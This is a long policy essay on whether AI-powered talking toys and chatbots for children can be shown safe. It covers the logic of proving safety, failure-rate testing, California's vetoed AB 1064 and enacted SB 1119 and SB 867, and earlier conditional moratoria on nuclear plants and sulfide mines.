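The FDA can approve a pacemaker because the law asks only for reasonable assurance that it is safe. The campaigners who want talking toys off the shelves until someone proves them safe have not said how much assurance they would accept. A critic can reply that no amount would ever be enough for a product that accepts any input. The argument has four steps:

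1. To call the plush bear safe is to make a claim about every conversation a child could have with it.
2. Any test ends after a finite number of conversations and leaves the rest untried.
3. One severe reply refutes the claim, but no number of harmless replies establishes it.
4. If a law allows the bear on sale only once its maker has demonstrated its safety, nobody can ever see the maker meet the condition.

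Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, express the asymmetry in formal logic. One example can prove that a program has an exploit, meaning an input that makes it do something it must never do, but no list of passed tests can prove that it has none, because that claim covers every input. They also prove that a cleverer search doesn't remove the problem. If an AI tester finds a conversation in which the bear teaches a child to light a match, anyone can check the transcript, but if the tester gives up after a billion attempts, such a conversation may still exist. The theorem covers methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out a proof for one particular bear, but nobody knows how to write one for a bear that runs on an LLM.

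### Why the demands can only grow

The fullest statement of the argument comes from computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts with predictions that have no deadline. The claim that a thief will guess a six-character password could come true tomorrow, but it can never turn out false. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but an expert could still have told him that the theft hadn't happened yet.

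Nobody can refute the claim that a particular protection is necessary. Suppose a campaigner says that no talking toy is safe without a ten-minute timer. To refute this, a maker would have to show that a toy without one is safe, which no observation can do. A single case of a child harmed by a toy with a working timer, however, would refute the claim that a timer is *sufficient*. The list of required guardrails can therefore grow in response to evidence but never shrink.

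Some of these guardrails will be useless, and nobody will be able to tell which. Rules can also become impossible to follow when people mistake sufficient protections for necessary ones. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop one breach from spreading to other accounts. But Herley cites a calculation that a user with 100 such passwords of reasonable strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. Rules for toys could conflict in a similar way. Parents can check what a toy bear said if it keeps every recording, and nobody can misuse the recordings if it keeps none. A regulator who considered both protections necessary would ban every toy bear, perhaps without realizing it.

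### Falsifiable and verifiable

The claim that a toy is safe is falsifiable but not verifiable, so "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word for it. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it; a claim is verifiable if some possible observation would establish it. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* illustrates the difference with the claim that all swans are white. One black swan refutes it, but no number of white swans establishes it. "This bear never gives a severe reply" has the same form. Popper would have counted its falsifiability as a virtue.

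| Claim about the bear | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| It never gives a severe reply | One transcript | Nothing a tester could observe |
| It will give a severe reply one day | Nothing | One transcript |
| It is not yet proven safe | Nothing, if nobody has said what counts as proof | Nothing has to, because people accept it by default |
| It gives at most nine severe replies per billion conversations in ordinary homes | Clearly more than that in a large sample | Nothing with certainty, but a large clean sample would support it strongly |

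A moratorium that lasts until someone proves the product safe depends on the claim that nobody has done so yet. No test can refute that claim unless someone has defined what counts as proof. The bans in California and New York end on set dates, so they don't formally depend on this claim, but their supporters could still use it as those dates approach. A legislator who wanted to renew California's ban in 2030 could say that the toys were still not proven safe, whatever the tests had found.

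A European court limited this kind of reasoning in a 2002 ruling on Pfizer's challenge to an EU ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed. The court held that officials could act without conclusive proof of a risk but couldn't rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", according to the legal commentary *Precautionary Principle*. PIRG's transcripts show more than a hypothetical risk in the toys it tested. But a regulator bound by this ruling couldn't ban a toy bear that had passed a large test just because the testers hadn't tried everything.

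### A claim that evidence can support

The claim that the bear is safe covers every conversation only if "safe" means it never fails. Lee and colleagues think AI developers should claim less. One of their sample claims covers only summarizing documents in approved company settings, and another is only that a system is at least as safe as its previous version.

The bear's maker could claim that a million bears, in homes with children aged 5 to 8, would average at most ten severe failures a year. As calculated earlier, 330 million test conversations without a severe failure would support this claim. A bear exactly at the limit would produce about three severe failures in a test of that size. Finding ten or more would count against the claim, because a bear within the limit would produce that many in at most about one in 900 such tests.

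One failure doesn't refute a claim like this, and a long run of successes supports it. Neither gives certainty, but the unfalsifiability argument works only if "demonstrate" means "put beyond all possible doubt", a standard of proof the FDA doesn't require for pacemakers.

Any test leaves some conversations untried, but a maker can sometimes cover those by other means. Someone who has read all of Hello Barbie's lines knows every reply the doll can give, and a timer stops the bear whatever the child says. Mathematicians can also prove that a whole program has a certain property. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers proved that seL4 kept secrets from programs that should not see them. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an intruder could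 infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor took to do its work, which the proof did not cover.

Proving the bear safe would become difficult even sooner, because someone would have to define dangerous advice precisely enough for a computer to check. A bear could obey a rule against the word "match" and still tell a child to use the little sticks next to the birthday candles.

### Three objections to using a rate

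A failure rate applies only to the conversations that children actually have, and nobody yet knows what those are. The doubt about untried inputs therefore becomes a doubt about the operational profile, which is the maker's estimate of how often each subject comes up. This doubt is easier to settle because the maker can check the profile against real conversations. If the maker expects fire to come up in one conversation in 1,000, then 100,000 real conversations should include about 100 about fire. If they include 300, the profile is wrong and the maker has to recalculate the failure rate. The maker also has to date the claim, because children's habits change.

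An average can also hide an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose once a century a faulty update makes 1,000 bears tell children to climb out of a window on the same evening. This adds ten failures a year on average, which is the whole allowance, yet there would be no sign of it in 99 years out of 100. Simulating more conversations with the current version would not reveal it either, because the fault comes from a future update. The maker would need a different kind of evidence, such as a record showing that every update goes to 50 bears first and stays there until someone has checked it.

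A measured rate of harm is much less useful for judging an AI system that could end human civilization than for judging toy bears, because even a million bears could do only limited harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but nobody could check such a figure by observing how often extinction happens. The argument that safety is impossible to demonstrate is therefore stronger for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) than for toys.

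The third objection is that someone could raise the standard after the maker has met it. A legislator could look at 330 million clean conversations and ask for a billion, because a larger test always rules out a smaller risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden on developers to show that a system is safe when they release it and "throughout its lifetime of operation". A toy maker would therefore have to keep showing that its bears were safe for as long as anyone owned one.

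Raising a standard is sometimes justified because, as Böhme points out, people recognize some flaws only in hindsight. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping pictures, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped part stayed in the file. Someone who cropped the number out of a photo of a credit card might still have shared the number. If a toy bear that had passed every test began asking children to keep secrets from their parents, the regulator should likewise add a test for that. A higher standard is harder to justify if nobody can name anything they have learned since they set the old one.

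### Whether fixing the criterion in advance helps

Legislators could prevent many unjustified increases in safety requirements by fixing the criterion before anyone runs the test. Herley and van Oorschot use the example of a man who claims that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. No counterexample can refute him, because he decides afterward who counts as a true Scotsman. A legislator could similarly decide what counts as a "properly tested" bear after seeing the results. In logic, Kang and Kim fix the rules of proof before choosing the statement to prove, because otherwise someone could choose rules that prove anything. A fixed criterion also prevents the maker from quietly dropping the tests that its bear failed.

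Fixing the criterion in law makes any later change easy to see, though the legislature can still amend the law. The philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues publicly registered their method before surveying scientists, then used different software, invited more people and changed the question. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) lists these changes with the reason for each, so readers can judge whether the reasons are good. A toy law could likewise require a regulator who raises the standard to publish the change and the reason for it.

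Lowering a standard that has risen too far is harder. Herley suggests stating in advance when a protection should make a visible difference, so that seeing none would count against it. Suppose the maker puts timers in half of its million bears to test whether the timers cut severe failures from ten a year per million bears to five. The half without timers would have about five failures a year and the other half two or three. The trial would need about nine years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting milder, more common mistakes would produce a result sooner, but the regulator would have to assume that timers affect severe failures in the same way.

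### Agreement among experts as a condition

Legislators could avoid defining proof of safety by asking whether experts are convinced. The best-known condition of this kind is in a statement released on October 22, 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they would lift only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the statement's full text.

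People can observe consensus, unlike safety across all inputs. Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries how strongly they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third answered within four weeks. A regulator could use the same kind of survey to ask whether superintelligence or a talking bear is safe.

The answer would depend on whom the regulator asked. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, because many have no public email address, and at one university they left out the psychology department, because checking everyone's background would have taken too long. Those choices were reasonable for a question about a virus, but a survey on superintelligence that left out industry would exclude many of the people who build the most advanced AI. A survey on toys that left out psychologists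 would exclude many experts on children. Including toy makers' employees would give a vote to people whose jobs depend on the result.

The wording of the question matters too. Coda Story reports that when Vickers had earlier asked his colleagues about the color of grass, expecting agreement, they argued about whether grass has a color at all or merely reflects light of certain wavelengths. "Is this bear safe?" would be harder to agree on, because it combines a question of fact with a question of values. The pediatricians who object to simulated companionship could accept every figure in the maker's report and still answer no.

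Someone also has to decide how much agreement is enough. *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot* required 75% of its medical panel to agree, and *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery* required 80%, so 78% agreement would be a consensus by the first standard but not the second. The flatfoot report also warns that a lack of consensus doesn't mean a treatment is inadvisable, but under the superintelligence statement, a lack of consensus would keep the prohibition in force.

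The statement doesn't specify what percentage of scientists must agree or who gets a vote, and its signatories disagree about what it calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", according to the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Scher and colleagues have since written a detailed version, with a halt that could last for decades. A council starting with the United States and China would govern the halt, so those two governments would have a large say in when there was enough scientific agreement.

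### Makers' claims that their products are safe

Companies also make claims that no evidence could refute. The second failure of Alilo's bunny did not refute the company's promise of a "rigorous and detailed review", because a rigorous review can still miss things. A maker can say that its toy is safe "in normal use" and then argue that a normal child would not have asked the tester's questions. Herley criticizes security experts for similarly warning about what a "sufficiently motivated attacker" could do without saying how much motivation is sufficient. He also notes that calling a measure a "best practice" makes no claim about whether it works.

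The largest AI developers have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of twelve companies, including how they plan to show that they can keep control of their models. No company gave evidence that its methods met its own thresholds. OpenAI scored highest on this point because it described what its methods should ensure, such as that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. But the evaluation found that such descriptions worked more as goals than as measurable limits.

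*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that claims nobody can check could lead people to trust or reject AI blindly. A parent choosing a talking bear has little except such claims to go on, because they can read the packaging but not the maker's transcripts. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the maker, provided that somebody specifies what evidence would meet it.

A maker could make a better claim without waiting for a law. It could announce that its bears held 540 million conversations between January and June, that its grader caught 80 of 100 planted failures, and that it found four severe replies in the real conversations. It could also promise to stop sales if it finds more than ten in a year. An auditor with access to the transcripts could check all of these figures, and parents would know whether the maker had kept its promise.

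## The argument that a proof-of-safety condition is a ban in practice

A law that allows a product only if it meets a safety condition is a *de facto ban* when no maker can meet that condition in practice, even if evidence could satisfy it in principle. Industry groups have argued that several laws on children's chatbots would work this way. The argument had its biggest success in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms.

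### What AB 1064 would have required

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the final version. A company could have offered a companion chatbot to someone under 18 only if the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of:

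- encouraging the child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or another suitable adult
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting agreement with the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
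- pursuing engagement in a way that overrides the other five guardrails

The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for damages. No agency would have reviewed chatbots in advance. The bill did not define "foreseeably capable", set an acceptable failure rate, or specify whether the company or the attorney general would bear the burden of proof.

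An earlier version of the bill also covered chatbots that "can foreseeably" cause a child to develop a harmful emotional attachment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Legislators dropped that item, so the final list was mostly acute harms that a reader could recognize in a transcript. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 8, according to the legislative analysis *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (Tosney, 2025).

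### The industry's objection

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, led a coalition against the bill. In the arguments that Tosney reproduces, the coalition wrote that it was unclear how a general-purpose AI model could comply "without completely banning all users under the age of 18". Its main example was a teenager who asks a chatbot how to lose weight and gets tips that would help most people. If the teenager has an undisclosed eating disorder, the same tips could count as encouraging it. The coalition also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real.

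The Santa example is stronger than the one about eating disorders. The bill covered encouraging disordered eating, and a court might well decide that ordinary advice to someone with a hidden disorder doesn't do that. But the bill would also have forbidden a talking bear to put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts, and many parents would want the bear to play along about Santa. Critics also complained that companies and regulators would have to decide what was true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*.

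But the coalition overstated how much the bill covered. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered earlier interactions to personalize later ones, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have turned off any one of these features for minors instead of excluding them. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) objected that nobody had defined an "emotion-based" question, so even asking whether a user needed anything might qualify, but it acknowledged that a chatbot could fall outside the definition if its developer configured it to retain no context. The bill probably would not have covered the plush bear if the toy had retained nothing between conversations, unless a court counted a child's earlier remarks in the same conversation as "prior interactions".

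In New York, business groups made a similar argument against a bill on "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, which legislators passed in June 2026. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo from the state's business lobby, argued that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Its main complaint was that the definitions were broad enough to cover educational and research tools. Legislators can fix that by narrowing the definitions, but this would not help with a condition that is impossible to meet.

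CCIA (2026) also called the New York bill an "unworkable ban" and suggested limiting it to children under 13, arguing that teenagers use the internet very differently and would lose more. That change would do little to help the maker of a toy bear for ages 5 to 8, because the bill would still cover children of that age.

### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Newsom accepted the coalition's main point. He wrote in his veto message that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products" by minors. He thought adolescents had to learn to use AI safely and couldn't learn if the state kept them away from it. He also promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

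Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign and called the bill's conditions "fundamental safety requirements". Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

Neither reply explains how a company could have shown that its chatbot complied. A requirement is fundamental if the harm it prevents is serious, but it can still be hard to meet. Requiring that a chatbot never encourage a child to commit suicide is about as basic as a requirement can be, yet nobody can prove that an LLM will never do it.

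### Three readings of "foreseeably capable"

Whether AB 1064 was a de facto ban depends mostly on two words the bill left undefined, which a court could have read in at least three ways.

| Meaning of "foreseeably capable" | The bear breaks the rule if | Is the rule a de facto ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Its maker could foresee that some conversation would lead to the harm | Yes, for open-ended products |
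| Probable | The harm is likely enough that the maker should expect it | It depends on the rate, and on how the court counts |
| Unprevented by reasonable care | The maker left out a precaution that a careful maker would have taken | No |

If the words mean "possible", AB 1064 was a zero-tolerance rule. Every company knows that LLMs sometimes fail. The legislature even said in the bill's findings that guardrails weaken in long conversations, so a company could hardly have claimed to be surprised by such a failure. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described the bill this way, as requiring companies to ensure that the technology "couldn't" do the listed things.

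If the words mean "probable", someone has to decide whether to measure the probability for each child or across all of a maker's sales. Suppose a million plush bears together average ten severe failures a year. Each child's chance of hearing one that year is about one in 100,000, which few people would call probable. But the maker can be almost certain that at least one bear will fail. If the maker had sold only a thousand bears, the chance of any failure that year would be about 1%. A court that measured across all sales could therefore find the same bear legal when a small company sold it and illegal when a large one did. A limit on the risk to each child would avoid this, but AB 1064 didn't have one.

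On the third reading, the ban objection is weak. A company complies by taking the precautions a careful competitor would take, even if a bad reply occasionally gets through. This reading is close to how the sponsors described their bill, but it fits the wording poorly. SB 243, which the legislature passed in the same session, requires "reasonable measures" against sexual content, and a court could infer that legislators left those words out of AB 1064 on purpose. The "possible" reading also fits the wording poorly, because courts usually try to give every word some effect, and "foreseeably" adds almost nothing if everyone can foresee that an LLM will sometimes fail.

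Company lawyers would have had to plan for the strictest plausible reading. If a court had counted each child as a separate violation, the maker of a million bears could have faced penalties of $25 billion. Newsom's worry was therefore reasonable, though the legislature could have addressed it by adding a sentence defining the phrase.

### What California enacted instead

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, then dropped it after child-safety and other civil society groups criticized it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), two parallel bills then built on the measure's framework. Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks introduced AB 2023, and Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119.

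AB 2023 never reached a final vote. On August 30 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

The table compares the vetoed bill with the June draft in GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) and the enacted law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

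| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | AB 2023 (June 2026 draft) | SB 1119 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop listed behavior | Chatbot "not foreseeably capable" of it | "Measures that prevent" it | "Reasonable measures to prevent" it |
| Risk assessment | None | Every year, covering the likelihood of harm and data from actual use | Before release of each new or substantially modified chatbot, with a summary of test results |
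| Independent audit | None | Every year | By 2029 for chatbots already available, then every two years |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child, plus punitive damages | $15,000 per affected child |

The word "reasonable" in SB 1119 removes most of the objection that a proof-of-safety condition is a ban in practice. Under AB 2023, every forbidden reply would have been a separate violation, so the maker of a toy bear that gave ten such replies a year would have broken the law ten times, however careful it had been. Under SB 1119, the maker complies if its precautions were reasonable. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

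SB 1119 lists fourteen kinds of behavior, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and claiming to be conscious. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Unless a parent changes the default settings, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into another or send push notifications, and it must stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Companies can show that they meet these rules much more easily than they can show that a chatbot will never flatter a child too much.

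The law sets no limit on how often a chatbot may fail. The final version also dropped AB 2023's requirements to assess the likelihood of harm and to draw on data from actual use. If a chatbot gave severe replies, a prosecutor could argue that a better filter would have been reasonable, but the law contains no figure that would settle the argument. An auditor would check the company's policies and how it tested its guardrails, but would have no pass mark for the results. Parents would see only a high-level summary of the audit.

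This matters for toys because SB 1119 isn't limited to phones and computers. If California's toy moratorium lapses in 2031 and legislators pass nothing else, talking plush bears could return to shops under SB 1119. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so a small toy maker could sell the bears for a year without one.

### An open ban in the same package

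Newsom signed SB 867, the toy moratorium, on the same day, as one of 13 bills to protect children from technology (Wiener 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). From January 2027, the bear's maker can't sell it in California, but the company can offer a seven-year-old the same character, running on the same model, through a tablet app.

The veto and the toy ban can be reconciled. Newsom's case against AB 1064 was about adolescents, who will need to understand AI for school and work, while a five-year-old can learn about it later. He also objected that the bill might unintentionally create a total ban, whereas SB 867 deliberately bans one kind of product until a stated date. AB 1064 had no sunset date, so any ban it caused would have lasted until legislators changed it.

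Some of the difference is still hard to justify. SB 867 covers toys for children up to 15, many of whom are the adolescents Newsom wanted to learn about AI. The bigger problem is that California would ban a chatbot in a toy but only regulate the same chatbot in an app. A soft bear might be riskier than a tablet because a child can hug it, sleep beside it and talk to it where no parent can see a screen. If so, the stricter rule for toys makes sense. Researchers could find out by giving some children a chatbot in a bear and others the same chatbot on a tablet. If the two groups fared the same, California would have little reason to treat the products differently.

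Newsom also signed a law that day requiring social media companies to remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto, arguing that the bill's broad definition would effectively ban social media for those users, Lecher reports. Newsom did not accept the ban argument this time. A company can at least turn off infinite scroll, and an inspector can confirm it in a minute, but no inspector could have confirmed that a chatbot was incapable of encouraging disordered eating.

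### Three meanings of "nobody can comply"

Opponents who call a safety condition a ban may mean that no product could ever meet it, that no product can meet it yet, or that no company could meet it and still make a profit. CCIA's coalition made more than one of these claims. It doubted that general-purpose models could comply at all, but it also predicted that developers would restrict minors' access to avoid lawsuits, which is a claim about cost.

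A single product that met the condition would disprove the first claim, that no product can meet it. Proving the claim takes an argument about the condition itself, because however many products fail, the next one might pass. If AB 1064 required harm to be impossible, Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts would be part of that argument for LLMs, if its assumptions hold. The theorem doesn't apply to a bear that only chooses among 5,000 human-reviewed lines. If the condition is a limit of ten severe failures a year, the first claim is probably false, since no known theorem rules out an open-ended bear that fails that rarely.

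Tests could settle the second claim. A regulator could publish a limit, invite companies to submit their best products and give them all the same hidden test. If every product failed by a wide margin, the claim would be true on that date, and the regulator could repeat the test a year later. Without such a test, people have to guess from what companies do. Character.AI, whose chatbots take on the personalities of characters, announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18. It had faced several lawsuits, but no law required the ban. OpenAI and Meta kept their teenage users and added parental controls. Character.AI's decision doesn't show whether the company doubted it could make its product safe enough or decided that teenagers weren't worth the legal risk.

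The third claim depends on prices. At one cent per conversation, the test of 330 million conversations described earlier costs $3.3 million, or $3.30 per bear if the maker sells a million bears. If the regulator requires the full test after every monthly update, the cost rises to about $40 per bear per year. FoloToy's Kumma bear sold for $99, so monthly tests would cost as much as the bear itself in two and a half years. The maker could charge a subscription or update the bear only twice a year. If a test conversation cost a tenth of a cent, even monthly tests would cost only about $4 per bear per year.

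A limit that protects every child equally can be affordable for a large toy company but a ban in practice for a small one. Suppose the limit is ten severe failures a year for every million children, regardless of which company made their bears. A company that has sold only a thousand bears needs the same 330 million test conversations as a large company, at a cost of $3,300 per bear. If each company could instead have ten failures a year in total, the small company's test would cost $3.30 per bear, but its customers could face a thousand times as much risk as the large company's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Innovators Network made a related argument that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

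A legislator should ask anyone who makes the third claim for the company's figures: the cost of a test, the number of tests a year, the price of the product and the profit without the tests. CCIA's letter gave none of these figures and no estimate of what compliance would cost. It did estimate that in the worst case California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in taxes. But that estimate assumed the ban the letter was warning about, because it supposed that the state would miss the main economic gains from AI with most practical uses "effectively banned".

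High costs can also be a reason to let a product disappear. For example, a company that can't afford to put brakes in its cars shouldn't sell them. The third claim is a good objection only if the product's benefits are large enough, or its risks small enough, that losing it would do more harm than good.

### The free-speech argument

The coalition also argued that AB 1064 would violate the First Amendment. Its letter cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The coalition wrote that minors have a right to receive speech as well as to speak, and that this right is stronger for older teenagers. It added that the bill was too vague for companies to know what it prohibited.

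Courts would first have to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. If they do, the argument threatens an explicit ban at least as much as a conditional one. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court required the state to show that its restriction was narrowly drawn, and a state could more easily defend a limit that good products can meet than a rule that excludes them all. *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Kandi Parsons, a lawyer who advises companies on children's privacy and AI, expects challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws that come close to First Amendment rights. A challenge to SB 867 would test the argument on much younger children than the teenagers CCIA emphasized.

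### Whether a ban would be the right result

Supporters of strict conditions can accept that no company can comply and still want the law. They can argue that if no company can show that its chatbot won't encourage a child toward suicide, none should offer one to children, because the child bears the risk while the company profits. AB 1064's findings described giving children chatbots without adequate protections as "a reckless social experiment". Common Sense Media made the same point about the New York bill, accusing technology companies of using children as "guinea pigs", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

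This argument is convincing if the condition measures danger. Suppose the limit is ten severe failures a year among a million children, and the best bear on the market has 5,000. Nobody can comply because every bear is too dangerous, and parents lose little by waiting for a better one. But legislators learn almost nothing about a product from its maker's failure to meet a zero-tolerance condition, so that failure can't justify keeping the product from children.

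Legislators who expect nobody to comply should say they are voting for a ban. Voters could then judge them for it, and companies wouldn't spend millions on tests they can't pass. The legislature would also have to discuss how long the ban should last and which products it should cover, as California did with SB 867. Some legislators are already this direct. The sponsor of the New York bill, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, announced its progress under the headline *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (New York State Senate, 2026), although the bill bans particular features rather than all chatbots.

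Legislators often won't know whether any company can meet a proof-of-safety condition, and setting one is one way to find out. They can be open about this by publishing the limit, explaining why they chose it, and acknowledging that the product will stay off the market if nobody meets it. A company that still called the law a ban would have to show which part of the condition it couldn't meet, and by how much.

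## What earlier conditional moratoria did

Governments have halted products before and made the restart conditional, usually on evidence of safety. Five such moratoria covered nuclear plants in California, sulfide mines in Wisconsin, silicone breast implants in the United States, genetically modified crops in the European Union, and ChatGPT in Italy. The shortest lasted four weeks, and the longest has lasted fifty years.

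These moratoria allow a rough test of the hypothesis that a moratorium will end because of evidence if its condition is specific, the maker can meet it, and people can study the product in the meantime. Otherwise, politicians would end it for other reasons, or it would stay in place.

### Nuclear plants in California

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". Under the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), the state's Energy Commission must find that such a method exists for permanent disposal, though no site has to be open yet. The commission then reports its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days if it gives reasons. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same finding, the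 legislature can stop it only by passing a law.

A utility that wants to build a nuclear plant can't meet this condition itself, because waste disposal is the federal government's job. The utility would have to wait however safe its reactor design was.

Two utilities sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because it accepted California's explanation that the purpose was economic. California argued that if storage pools filled up with used fuel, reactors might have to close, and nuclear power would become unpredictable and expensive. An Assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, and the justices rejected the argument that a state could halt construction until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. The case upheld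 the most durable of the five stops, but its value as a precedent for safety conditions is therefore limited.

In 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment declaring that a new waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House left the amendment out, partly to avoid affecting the California case. If it had become law, the utilities could have argued that California's condition was met before anyone had buried any waste.

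The federal government was supposed to start taking used fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical, legal and management problems stalled the project. *AB 2647* (2026), a June analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, confirms that the Energy Commission has never made the required finding.

The moratorium allows some study. The commission can accept and process applications, but it can't grant them, and nobody can start permanent construction. Few companies would pay for an application on those terms. The Supreme Court noted that a plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and that one utility had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice. The moratorium also permits modeling studies, but according to Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a clean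 electricity supply because of it.

In February 2026 Calderon and a Republican colleague introduced AB 2647, which would have let California approve reactor technologies federally licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May, legislators had turned the bill into a study, as ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports. The amended bill became law on September 30. The Energy Commission must assess advanced nuclear power by January 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026), and the moratorium remains in force.

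Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that legislators now worry much less about storing used fuel than about meeting the state's clean energy goals. If they end the moratorium on new nuclear plants, it will probably be because they want the electricity more than their predecessors did. Even then, the state might not get a new reactor. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility or independent power producer has shown any interest in building one at current costs.

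### Sulfide mines in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) set a condition for mining sulfide ore that a company could, in principle, meet. Sulfide ores can produce sulfuric acid and release toxic metals when mining exposes them to air and water. The company had to identify a mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without polluting it. The rock at each mine had to be capable of producing acid. The company couldn't use a mine on the federal list of the most contaminated sites, or one whose owner had gone out of business and left nobody liable.

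The act defined pollution as damage that a legal proceeding had found to violate an environmental law. A settlement counted even if the company admitted nothing. A mine could still fail without any prosecution, because the company also needed monitoring data showing no significant pollution.

One example of a clean mine was enough to meet this condition, whereas no single example could establish that "the bear never gives a severe reply". The applicant could also search two countries for the best example. If each mine had only a 1% chance of staying clean, a search of 300 mines would have a 95% chance of finding at least one clean mine. Meeting the condition would therefore have been weak evidence that the next mine would be clean, especially as the example didn't have to resemble the proposed mine. Legislators had repeatedly rejected amendments requiring similar geology.

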